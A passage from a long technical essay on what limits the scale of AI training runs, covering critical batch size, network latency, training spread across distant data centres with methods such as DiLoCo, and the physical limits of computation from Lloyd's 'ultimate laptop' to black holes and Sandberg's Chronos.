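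largest possible progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, a step makes half the maximum possible progress. A batch ten times as large achieves 91 per cent of that maximum, so ten times as much arithmetic per step yields less than twice the progress.

How far batches can grow depends on how the critical batch size changes as models improve. Better models make smaller errors, and it takes more text to work out how to correct them. From this, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjecture that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, so a model eight times as large could use batches twice as large. Their simulations already include this growth, and Epoch AI says that training runs larger than about 7 × 10³¹ FLOP would require batches to grow even faster.

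Experiments suggest that batches can be larger. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the critical batch size grows as D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI gives their formula as 17.75 × D^0.47, while *Power Lines* (2025) gives the constant as 22.91. For a run at the wall, with 7.2 quadrillion tokens, these constants give a batch of 500 to 650 million tokens, more than a hundred times the four million in the original calculation. The delays would then total 13 to 17 hours instead of 90 days.

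However, Zhang's formula comes from a model with 302 million parameters, and a model at the wall would have about a million times as many. When Epoch AI uses the same formula in its full model of training, the loss of efficiency begins at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. It would begin at 3 × 10³³ FLOP under a still steeper rule from DeepSeek's researchers, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that rather optimistic.

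Later measurements partly support this account. *Power Lines* also finds that the critical size grows as a power of the number of training tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million. The lowest error it could reach hardly changed, so even the largest batch was below the critical size. Zhang's formula, with the larger constant, predicts a critical size of about 1.2 million for this run. The experiment used a different training method, so it doesn't contradict the formula, but it suggests that the method can change the critical size.

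*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size at different points during the training of OLMo, a family of open models. It was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off, and the pattern was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The levelling off suggests that batches can't usefully keep growing throughout a run. This doesn't contradict *Power Lines*, which compares whole runs of different lengths instead of following one run. The similarity between the two models fits Zhang's finding that the number of parameters matters little by itself.

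In the OLMo experiment, the researchers also started with small batches and enlarged them as the critical batch size rose. The smaller model reached a slightly lower error in 43 per cent fewer steps. If the same saving were possible at the largest scale, it would raise the latency wall about threefold.

None of these experiments comes near the size of a frontier run. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that such tests are too expensive for most researchers, and that developers who vary the batch size during large runs haven't disclosed the principles behind their schedules. Epoch AI suspects that the leading companies have measured the critical batch size and kept the results private.

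### Shallower models

Fewer layers would mean fewer exchanges per step. With half as many layers, the limit would be four times as high, as long as the model was wide enough to have the same number of parameters and learned equally well.

Nobody has published a good test of that condition. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that in the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the number of layers grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.27, so a model with ten times as many parameters had nearly twice as many layers. But Hoffmann's team chose those numbers of layers and didn't check whether shallower models would have done as well.

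DeepSeek-V3 is about as deep as this rule predicts. It has 61 layers, and the rule gives 63 for the 37 billion parameters that the model uses on any one token. Those are the parameters to count because the amount of arithmetic in a training run also depends on them. The rule would give about 137 layers for all 671 billion parameters, but this difference is not evidence that developers have found a way around the rule.

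Other researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss of quality. Epoch AI takes this as a hint that some layers may be unnecessary from the start. The evidence is weak, because a model may need a layer during training even if it can work without that layer afterwards.

Developers could also reduce the number of steps by training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI dismisses this because the resulting model would be worse for the same amount of arithmetic. Developers also have a commercial reason to use more tokens per parameter, since a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. At 80 tokens per parameter, the latency wall would be a quarter as high.

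### Faster networks

Better hardware could help too, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that improving one aspect of it at a time achieves little. They simulated a three-month run on H100s with various improvements and recorded how large the run could get before efficiency fell below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain.

| Hardware | Efficient up to |
|---|---|
| H100 servers as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
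| All latencies cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| All chips linked as fast as those in one server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Improving only the latency soon makes bandwidth the limit, and vice versa. The last figure is above the original latency wall because shorter delays also raise the wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut in latency may be the most possible without a fundamentally different technology, since an exchange would then take only several times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory.

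Epoch AI reports that latency has improved less since 2017 than any other important measure of these chips' performance. Even if engineers halved the network's share of the 9 microseconds, as Taneja's team did for an exchange among eight chips, the wall would rise by a factor of only 1.8, because the chip's own share would remain.

A different network layout could speed up exchanges between servers. Epoch AI suggests a mesh, which links every server directly to every other, so that the delay no longer grows with the number of levels in a tree. This would require much more complicated cabling. *UB-Mesh* (2025) proposes a similar data-centre network, made up of nested groups with direct links inside each group.

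Larger groups of closely linked chips would also help, but only a little. Epoch AI's figure of 50 microseconds is for servers of eight chips. If its formula also held for cabinets of 72, the exchange would take about 42 microseconds.

Engineers already run into latency at much smaller scales. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open model, on up to 4,096 accelerators of a Swiss supercomputer. Once the system ran correctly and reliably, communication became the main bottleneck. Each exchange had a fixed delay, so the many small exchanges of gradients slowed training even though the network had spare bandwidth. The engineers could combine them into fewer, larger exchanges because they didn't depend on one another. The 480 exchanges in the formula do depend on one another, so engineers can't merge them without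 changing the model.

### How close the largest runs are

When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published their model, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's training run at almost 10²⁷ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the same figure and credits it to the New York Times, so the two are a single estimate. OpenAI hasn't published a number.

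The estimate fits what Infobae reports about the hardware. For 100,000 chips to perform 9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 to 120 days, each would have to average about 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is roughly the top speed of an H100 at the precision normally used in training, and newer chips are faster.

A run of that size uses about a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁸ operations at which efficiency starts to fall, and a twenty-thousandth of the number at the latency wall. With a batch of four million tokens and 120 layers, latency alone would have accounted for about 16 hours of Astra's training, or less than 1 per cent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next run to use 400,000 chips, according to Infobae. If those chips were as fast as Astra's and ran for as long, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, a fifth of the number at which efficiency starts to fall.

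The largest training runs have been growing fourfold to fivefold each year. At that rate they would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about two years and the latency wall in six or seven. Epoch AI expects other constraints to limit runs first, and estimates that electricity and chip production will allow runs of up to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Its median forecast is that a single developer could by then use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training. A three-month run at the latency wall would need 2.6 billion.

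The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, only a fourteenth of what such a run would use, although images and video could make up much of the difference. Three months on 2.6 billion chips would cost between $14 trillion and $20 trillion at the $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour that Infobae uses for Astra. That is about a quarter to a third of the roughly $60 trillion that all the world's workers earn in a year.

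## A training run spread over distant sites

Developers can spread a training run across data centres hundreds of kilometres apart by dividing each batch of text among them, as long as the sites combine their results at the end of each step. Signals take milliseconds to travel between the sites, while a step can last several seconds, so the delay slows training very little. Transmitting the data takes longer than this delay, and hardware failures can waste more time than either. Unlike brains, the sites can also train separately for hundreds of steps and then merge their weights.

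### Power and land

Developers link sites mainly because they can't get enough electricity at any one of them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* projects that the largest training clusters will need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can generate. Utilities hesitate to build for a single customer of that size because it might go bankrupt or need less power than expected. Even a request to connect 200 MW to the grid takes over four and a half years to process.

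Microsoft has linked two of its Fairwater data centres, one in Wisconsin and one in Atlanta. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread the work over several sites. Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer one large campus as long as they can power it, because links between sites can fail and every site needs its own permits.

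### What has to travel

A round trip through 1,000 km of optical fibre takes 10 ms. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*, the two Fairwater sites are roughly 700 miles apart, so a round trip between them takes at least 11 ms.

To find out whether such delays matter, Epoch AI planned a hypothetical 10 GW training run using data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by a 4,800 km loop of fibre. Their 3.7 million accelerators would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, about 55 times the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and be trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. Training would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.

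At the end of each step, the sites pass their gradients around the loop and add them up. The time this takes has two main parts:

travel: 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 ms

transmission: 72 trillion × 16 bits / 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 ms

The switches at all the sites together add less than a millisecond. The total delay is a little over a fifth of a second, so the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The extra time could be shorter, because the sites can start sending some gradients while still calculating others.

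Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. But the network would cost about $410 million, while the data centres would cost $90 billion and the cabinets of chips another $150 billion. Developers could therefore afford more bandwidth, which would leave the 24 ms of travel time as the minimum delay.

The result depends heavily on the batch size, which is uncertain for models this large. Smaller batches mean shorter steps. The first row below uses Epoch AI's batch size, the second uses roughly the critical batch size that Zhang's formula predicts, and the third uses the largest batch size in DeepSeek-V3's training.

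| Tokens per batch | Length of a step | Travel time as a share of the step | Travel and transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 4.8 s | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 350 million | 1.5 s | 1.6% | 14% |
| 63 million | 0.27 s | 9% | 79% |

Light delay would become the main limit only for much larger runs. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI assumed an 11,000 km loop around the United States and two trips around it per step, which take 110 ms. At most 240 million steps would fit into 300 days. With 60 million tokens per batch, that allows a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, about the same as Epoch AI's estimate of the latency wall for a nine-month run inside one data centre.

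### Sites that stay in step

Google has trained models across several data centres since at least 2023. Its report *Gemini* (2023) describes splitting each copy of Gemini Ultra among chips within a "superpod", a closely linked group of accelerators, and placing different copies in different superpods. The hundreds of exchanges between layers therefore stayed inside a superpod, and only the gradients had to travel between data centres. All copies updated their weights together, and Google found its network's latency and bandwidth sufficient for this.

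*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same arrangement for a later model, with 8,960 accelerators in each group. Google doesn't say how far apart the data centres were. Epoch AI suspects they were two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps on one campus, in which case Gemini is weak evidence about training over long distances. Nvidia ran a better test of distance in May 2025, when it trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

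Failures were a bigger problem for Gemini than signal delay. During the 2.5 run, hardware faults interrupted training several times an hour. Previously, each interruption had lasted ten minutes or more while the system waited for healthy machines. Google's engineers changed the software so that training continued without the affected chips, which shortened the interruptions to tens of seconds. Thirty seconds is still as long as 3,000 round trips over 1,000 km of fibre. The chips spent 93.4 per cent of the run computing. About half of the remaining time was spent on these reconfigurations, and the other half on rare cases in which reconfiguration failed.

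*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a similar measure for Gemini 1.0, which was 97 per cent at a smaller scale. More chips mean more failures, and when all the copies must update together, a failure anywhere delays them all.

Microsoft puts more emphasis on delay. Its *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" in linking accelerators tightly. Each Fairwater building has two storeys so that engineers can place cabinets above one another and use shorter cables. A dedicated fibre network connects the sites. Its routes are as straight as possible and have few points where equipment converts light to electricity and back, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*.

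The chips that share a copy of the model exchange data hundreds of times per step, while the sites need to do so only once. This is why it can make sense to add a storey to save a few metres of cable and still link the building to another one 700 miles away. A cable that is 100 m shorter saves half a microsecond, and the link to Atlanta adds more than 5 ms.

Even so, half a microsecond on each of 480 exchanges adds only a quarter of a millisecond per step. For training, at least, Microsoft's remark about the speed of light seems exaggerated. Microsoft also lists bandwidth, reliability and cost as advantages of shorter cables. Its accounts of Fairwater describe the design but give no measurements from a training run across both sites.

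### Training alone, then merging

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that lets sites communicate far less often. The name is short for "distributed low-communication."

1. All M sites start with the same weights, θ, and each has its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, called inner steps, in the usual way. Site m ends up with the weights θₘ.
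3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, θ − θₘ. The sites then average these changes:

   Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

4. The sites treat Δ as if it were the gradient from one very large step and use it to update the original θ. This is the outer update. Every site then starts the next round from the new weights.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50, and training raises it to 0.56 at one site and 0.52 at another. Simply averaging the two results would give 0.54, an increase of 0.04. DiLoCo's outer update also has momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the weight has been rising for several rounds, momentum pushes it up further. DiLoCo's developers found that this update produced much better models than simple averaging.

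*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reported that eight groups of chips training this way did as well as groups that synchronised at every step, with 500 times less communication. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) instead describes the result as a small loss in quality at 500 inner steps.

Sites that communicate less often can also be further apart. The table below assumes that a step takes 5 seconds and that developers accept round trips adding 5 per cent to that time. It uses the speed of light in fibre and leaves out the time to transmit the data.

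| How often the sites exchange data | Time between exchanges | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 480 times per step | 10 ms | 50 km |
| Once per step | 5 s | 25,000 km |
| Every 100 steps | 8 minutes | 2.5 million km |
| Every 500 steps | 42 minutes | 12.5 million km |

Places on Earth are at most about 20,000 km apart along the surface, so even sites that synchronise at every step could be anywhere on the planet if they had enough bandwidth. DiLoCo's practical advantage on Earth is that it needs much less bandwidth.

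In the original method, the sites still send everything at once at the end of a round. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times, and the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. These changes and a more compact number format reduce the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary training, according to Epoch AI.

The merged model gets slightly worse as the number of sites increases. Using measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single site to train an equally good model.

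Sites can also save bandwidth by leaving out part of each update. The DeMo method sends large changes first and holds small ones back until they have built up. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) extended DeMo and reached an error similar to that of full synchronisation in much less time.

### When a site is late

DiLoCo and its streaming version still require every site to finish a round before any can complete the merge. Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They describe the problem in terms of the CAP theorem, which Lee and colleagues turned into a formula for the trade-off between waiting and disagreement. Ordinary training requires identical weights everywhere, so it stops when a part fails. The new method lets the weights differ for a while so that most of the system can keep running.

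Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed. A separate program called the syncer keeps a reference copy of the weights, which are divided into 24 fragments. At each step the syncer collects the versions of one fragment from the learners that are ready, merges them and sends the result back. Learners that have processed more text count for more in the merge. An exchange can take up to two steps without delaying training, and each fragment is merged once every 24 steps.

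To test how long the syncer should wait, the team trained a model with 2 billion parameters on eight learners of different speeds. The scores below are averages over standard tests, and higher is better.

| When the syncer merges | Time spent training | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When all eight learners have reported | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one has reported | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
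| After one has reported and a short extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Waiting for every part of the system left chips idle, and not waiting at all produced a worse model. The short wait avoided nearly all of the idle time and the loss in model quality because it fit within the time left over from the two-step allowance. Designers of a large system may therefore not have to choose between stopping for every part and ignoring the slow ones.

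The team also simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. Each chip failed once a year on average, so a chip failed somewhere in the system about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training with Google's newer recovery software spent 58 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 per cent for eight decoupled learners. Both methods produced 5-billion-parameter models with similar test scores. (Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026), gives 27 per cent for ordinary training without the recovery software.) The experiments used thousands of real chips, and the larger system was only simulated.

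Douillard also reports a real run across four US regions that trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It was more than 20 times as fast as training with conventional synchronisation. At 16 bits per parameter, sending a full set of gradients over such links takes 38 to 96 seconds, while light takes about 20 ms to travel 4,000 km through fibre. Nearly all the time saved must therefore have come from needing less bandwidth or from overlapping communication with training.

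Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared the quality of decoupled and ordinary training only for models with up to 9 billion parameters. The decoupled method did better relative to ordinary training as models grew, but DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is far outside the range they tested.

### Training over the internet

A large company can lay its own fibre between a few sites, but volunteers and small firms have to use the public internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats their projects as a separate kind of training. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 at that speed, with an exchange at every step, would take 5,000 years. Merging every 500 steps would reduce this to about ten years. Signal delay would add only about seven hours even with an exchange at every step, assuming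 a tenth of a second for each of the model's 235,000 steps.

By the end of 2025, the largest completed models included INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Consilience, with 40 billion. Covenant AI was training one with 72 billion, and Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on it, *Covenant-72B*. INTELLECT-1's computers alternated between training separately for about 38 minutes and merging their results for 7. They used basic DiLoCo with 100 inner steps. Newer versions of DiLoCo could overlap much of the merging with training.

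Volunteers' computers can also help with reinforcement learning. More than 800 machines took part in training INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters. In this kind of training, the machines can write answers with weights that are two to five steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for each new version.

These projects are still much smaller than frontier training runs. The completed runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is at least 1,500 times as high. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that internet training had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest runs, and that it would take about five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued.

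Epoch AI doubts that internet projects can find enough chips to keep growing that fast. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, at its peak could have done a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a forty-fifth of Astra's. A network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin's could do a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times Astra's. Epoch AI thinks the techniques could work at the frontier but expects internet projects to stay behind for the rest of the decade.

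### What brains can't merge

A DiLoCo run is modular between merges, because each site trains on its own text and receives no updates from the others. Each merge gives all the sites the same weights again, so the run produces a single model even though it is modular for most of training.

Ringo and colleagues argued that the brain's hemispheres specialised because the connections between them are slow. Training sites don't have to specialise, however slow their links are, because each has a complete copy of the model and receives what the others have learned at the next merge. The brain can't merge its hemispheres this way because they don't have matching synapses whose strengths could be averaged, and it has no way to copy all of one side's connections to the other.

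A site that has fallen behind can also catch up by copying, whereas a person who has missed years of schooling has to learn the material from the beginning. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a learner that returns after a long failure gets the current state from another learner and resumes from there. The 671 GB of weights in DeepSeek-V3 would take about 18 minutes to send over a link of 5 gigabits per second.

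Brains are therefore a poor guide to how far apart the parts of an artificial system can be while it learns, but a better one while it thinks. Merging copies of a model doesn't speed up the exchanges within a single thought, because a layer that needs the output of the layer below can't use an old average instead. Two copies of a finished model in Wisconsin and Atlanta contain the same knowledge, but neither has access to the question the other is answering.

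Merging also doesn't make the mind larger. Every DiLoCo site has to hold the whole model, so adding a site lets the run process more text in the same time but doesn't add parameters.

To train a model too big for any one site, developers have to divide the model itself. The company Pluralis Research has done this over the internet with an 8-billion-parameter model, compressing by up to a hundredfold the data that pass between layers. Epoch AI notes that slow links matter less for wider models, since doubling a layer's width doubles the data it sends but quadruples its arithmetic. But the exchanges between layers still have to happen one after another, and compression doesn't reduce the delay set by distance.

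## A computer at the limits of physics

Most of the delay in today's AI systems comes from chips, switches and software, all of which engineers can improve. But even the fastest parts that physics allows would not shorten the time a signal spends travelling across a machine of a given size, and they would go through far more steps while they waited for it. Packing the parts more densely shortens the signal's path, but in the forms of matter that physicists have considered, denser parts also run faster, and their speed rises by a larger factor than the distance falls. A black hole may be an exception, but nobody knows whether one can compute.

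### A serial machine the size of a grain of sand

The computer scientist James Demmel, in *How fast can a serial computer be?*, considers a machine with one processor that does a trillion calculations a second and needs a new item from memory for each. Light travels 0.3 mm in a trillionth of a second, so the whole memory has to lie within that distance r of the processor:

r < (300,000 km/s) / (10¹² per second) = 0.3 mm

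If the memory holds a trillion items on a flat chip 0.3 mm square, each item gets a square about 0.3 nanometres wide, the size of a small atom. The 0.3 mm limit counts only the trip from memory to processor. If the processor first has to send a request, the limit halves to 0.15 mm.

Stacking the memory in layers gives each item much more room. In a cube 0.3 mm wide, each of the trillion items would have a space 30 nanometres wide, enough for more than a million atoms. The processor can also request many items early, so that they travel at the same time, but only if it can determine in advance which ones it will need. When each item contains the address of the next, the processor must wait for one to arrive before requesting another, and the limit applies in full.

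Stacking also doesn't stop the longest fetch from getting slower as memory grows. At a fixed density, a thousand times as much memory fills a ball ten times as wide, so the longest fetch takes ten times as long. Milani, in a thesis at the University of Padua, points out that no physical machine can keep fetch time constant however large its memory is, although the standard theoretical model of a computer assumes this.

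### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, worked out how powerful a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could be. He called it the "ultimate laptop" and set aside the question of how to build it.

Its speed depends on its energy. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E needs at least this long to do so:

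shortest flip time = πħ / 2E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The machine can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. If it could use its entire mass as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit would be 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more bits doesn't change the total rate, because each bit then has less energy and flips more slowly.

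The machine's memory depends on how many distinguishable states it can be in, which physicists measure as entropy. Lloyd treated the kilogram as pure light in a litre box at about 600 million degrees, and estimated a memory of 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. This figure depends only weakly on which particles are present, since 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise it only tenfold.

Sharing 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations among 2.1 × 10³¹ bits lets each bit flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second, or once every 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The machine is about 10 cm wide, so light crosses it in 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. If R is half the width and I is the number of bits, the ratio of the two times is

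(2R/c) / (πħI/2E) = 4RE / (πħcI) ≈ 10¹⁰

This is the delay ratio S, with the time a bit takes to flip as the cycle time. For a 2 GHz processor of the same width, S would be about 0.7. Replacing its parts with the fastest possible ones would therefore raise S by a factor of about ten billion.

In *Black Hole Computers*, a popular account of this work, Lloyd and Ng (2004) describe the laptop as a vast array of processors that work almost independently. Its bits are about 4 picometres (trillionths of a metre) apart, and light travels only about 12 picometres while one of them flips. A bit can therefore influence only its near neighbours before it flips again.

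The laptop could still think very quickly as a whole. If a thought took as long as a signal takes to cross the machine, the laptop could have three billion thoughts per second, compared with about ten for a human. But each bit would flip more than eight billion times per thought, nearly always without new information from the far side of the machine.

### Squeezing the laptop

Suppose someone compresses the laptop without removing any energy. It can still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and signals now cross it sooner. But its memory shrinks too, in proportion to R^(3/4), so each remaining bit has more energy and flips faster. The delay ratio therefore falls only as

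R / R^(3/4) = R^(1/4)

A laptop a ten-thousandth as wide would still have a tenth of the original ratio.

Compression ends when the machine becomes a black hole, an object so dense that its gravity traps light. A one-kilogram machine reaches this point at a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, about a trillionth of the radius of a proton. If the formula for the memory of hot light still held at that size, the ratio would be about 3,500.

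It drops much further because black holes follow a different formula, in which memory is proportional to surface area. This gives the one-kilogram hole 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about 25,000 times as many as the formula for light. With the same energy spread over more bits, each one flips more slowly, in about 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds. A signal takes about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds to travel halfway round the hole. The ratio of the two times is

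ln 2 / π ≈ 0.22

Lloyd treats the times as equal because they differ by less than a factor of ten, and concludes that the black hole is a serial computer. In effect, every bit can send a signal to every other bit during a single operation, so the hole "acts as a single unit", as Lloyd and Ng put it.

Lloyd also argues that ordinary matter can never get this far. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold, given its size and energy. Only black holes reach the bound, so any other machine holds fewer bits than a black hole of the same size and energy, and each bit flips faster relative to the crossing time. He puts the resulting minimum for S at one. With all the constants included, the minimum is about 0.14, so his figure is right only as an order of magnitude.

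The black hole's memory of 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, about five petabytes, could store some 240 bits for every synapse in a human cortex, based on Shainline's count of 1.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. But a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds by Lloyd's estimate, or 10⁻²¹ seconds according to his later article with Ng.

A heavier black hole lasts longer but runs more slowly, because its flip time grows in proportion to its radius. One with the mass of the Sun would have a radius of 3 km, and each of its bits would flip only about 7,000 times per second. Its ratio would still be 0.22. A black hole of any size could therefore be unified in this sense, but only because the bits of a larger one flip more slowly.

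### Established physics and conjecture

The speed limit is a theorem of quantum mechanics. Small quantum computers that store bits in atomic nuclei already flip those bits as fast as the energy available for each flip allows. The memory estimate for the one-litre laptop comes from applying standard thermodynamics to light.

But nobody knows how to control such a machine. Lloyd and Ng note that a kilogram of matter turned entirely into energy would release as much energy as a 20-megaton hydrogen bomb. Errors are another obstacle, because the machine has to send information about them out through its surface, and this information can't leave faster than light. The highest error rate it can tolerate is therefore about 2/S, or roughly one error in every few billion operations. Even at an error rate of one in ten billion, the machine would need a flow of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output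 of the Sun. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

He also describes a less extreme computer made of ordinary matter, which would store about one bit per atomic nucleus and flip each bit 10¹⁵ times per second. Memory this dense seems more achievable, since quantum computers have already stored bits on single nuclei. If the computer were as wide as the laptop, its delay ratio would be about 330,000, so even this version would be highly parallel.

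The black hole is much more speculative. Most physicists accept the formula for its entropy, although nobody has measured that entropy. To be useful as a computer, the hole would have to release its result in Hawking radiation, the faint glow that theory predicts for black holes. Stephen Hawking originally calculated that this radiation would be random and carry no information about what had fallen in.

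By 2004 most physicists, Hawking included, thought the information does come out of the black hole, but Lloyd and Ng called the issue contentious and described several rival explanations. In one, quantum entanglement transfers the information to the outgoing radiation. In another, the hole is a tangle of strings that stores the information and gradually releases it. A full account would need a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't have.

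Even if the information comes out, the black hole might not work as a mind. A ratio near one means that a signal has time to connect all the bits within one operation, but it doesn't show that the bits would influence one another usefully or that anyone could choose what the hole computes.

### Chronos

Sandberg looked for a denser machine that is not a black hole. His design, Chronos, is a ball of quark matter, a substance that may form when extreme pressure crushes atomic nuclei together. It has a radius of 100 km and a mass of 5 × 10³⁵ kg, or about 250,000 Suns. Its builders would collapse a globular cluster, a dense ball of old stars, to make it. It could perform about 10⁸⁵ operations per second.

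The parts of Chronos work at the speed of nuclear reactions, which gives it an S of 3 × 10²⁰. Sandberg's planet-sized design has 90 times the radius, but its parts take a picosecond per step and its S is only 4 × 10¹⁰. Chronos is much smaller, yet news from its far side is seven billion times as old when measured in steps of its own parts. (The figure for Chronos assumes a step of about 10⁻²⁴ seconds. With the 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds that the same paper gives for nuclear reactions, S would be about 8 × 10¹⁹.)

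To have an S of 1, a piece of Chronos could be only 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres across, which is smaller than a proton and leaves room for one or a few bits. The table compares this with other kinds of matter. The distances between bits follow from the highest densities that Sandberg and Lloyd give.

| Parts | Time per step | Light travels per step | Distance between bits | Bits in a row that a signal passes |
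|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 10⁻¹⁵ s | 300,000 pm | 600 pm | about 500 |
| Ultimate laptop | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ s | 12 pm | 4 pm | about 3 |
| Quark matter | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ s | 0.0012 pm | 0.0005 pm | about 3 |

The bits in a computer made of quark matter are about a million times closer together than in one made of molecules, but they also flip 250 million times faster. A signal therefore reaches fewer of them in one step.

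Chronos probably couldn't exist. By Sandberg's formula, a mass of 5 × 10³⁵ kg becomes a black hole if it fits within a radius of about 740,000 km, and Chronos is over 7,000 times smaller than that. He relies on rapid rotation to prevent collapse, but no part of the ball can move faster than light, which limits its rotation. A rough estimate that ignores the curvature of space puts this limit several thousand times below what his formula for rotating bodies requires.

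If Chronos did collapse, it would become a black hole whose bits flipped about once every 35 seconds. But Sandberg's comparison doesn't depend on such an enormous mass. A ball the size of a neutron star, with a radius of about 10 km, can support itself. If its parts could compute at nuclear speed, S would still be about 10¹⁹.

### What parallel algorithms leave out

Computer scientists reached similar conclusions by studying algorithms. In the 1980s, many of them measured the time a parallel computation takes by counting its steps, as if signals arrived instantly. By that measure, a machine could solve some very hard problems quickly. One processor passes the problem to two others, each of which passes it to two more, and after n rounds about 2ⁿ processors can each test a different answer.

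Vitanyi (1986), in *Non-Sequential Computation and Laws of Nature*, objected that the processors take up space. Packed as tightly as possible, 2ⁿ processors of unit volume fill a ball of radius

R = (3 × 2ⁿ / 4π)^(1/3)

After 90 rounds there would be about 10²⁷ processors. If each occupied one cubic metre, the ball would be nearly as large as the Sun, and light would take more than two seconds to travel from its centre to its surface. Any computation that uses 2ⁿ processors therefore takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/3), however few steps it has.

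Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, proved a limit that depends on the problem itself. For a three-dimensional machine solving a problem with I inputs, K outputs and T computations, the time grows at least as fast as the largest of

I^(1/3), K^(1/3) and T^(1/4)

The fourth root comes from how much work can contribute to one result. In time t, signals can reach the result from a ball whose volume grows as t³. Each unit of volume can do work proportional to t, so the total work grows as t⁴.

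Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 tables of numbers, as a language model might, takes 10¹² multiplications. With unlimited processors and instant signals, this would need about 15 rounds, one to multiply and 14 to add up the results in pairs. When signals take time to travel, the time must grow at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of operations, which is 1,000 here. This rule doesn't give an exact number of rounds, but it means the time can't stay close to 15 rounds as the tables get larger.

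### A theorem about wires

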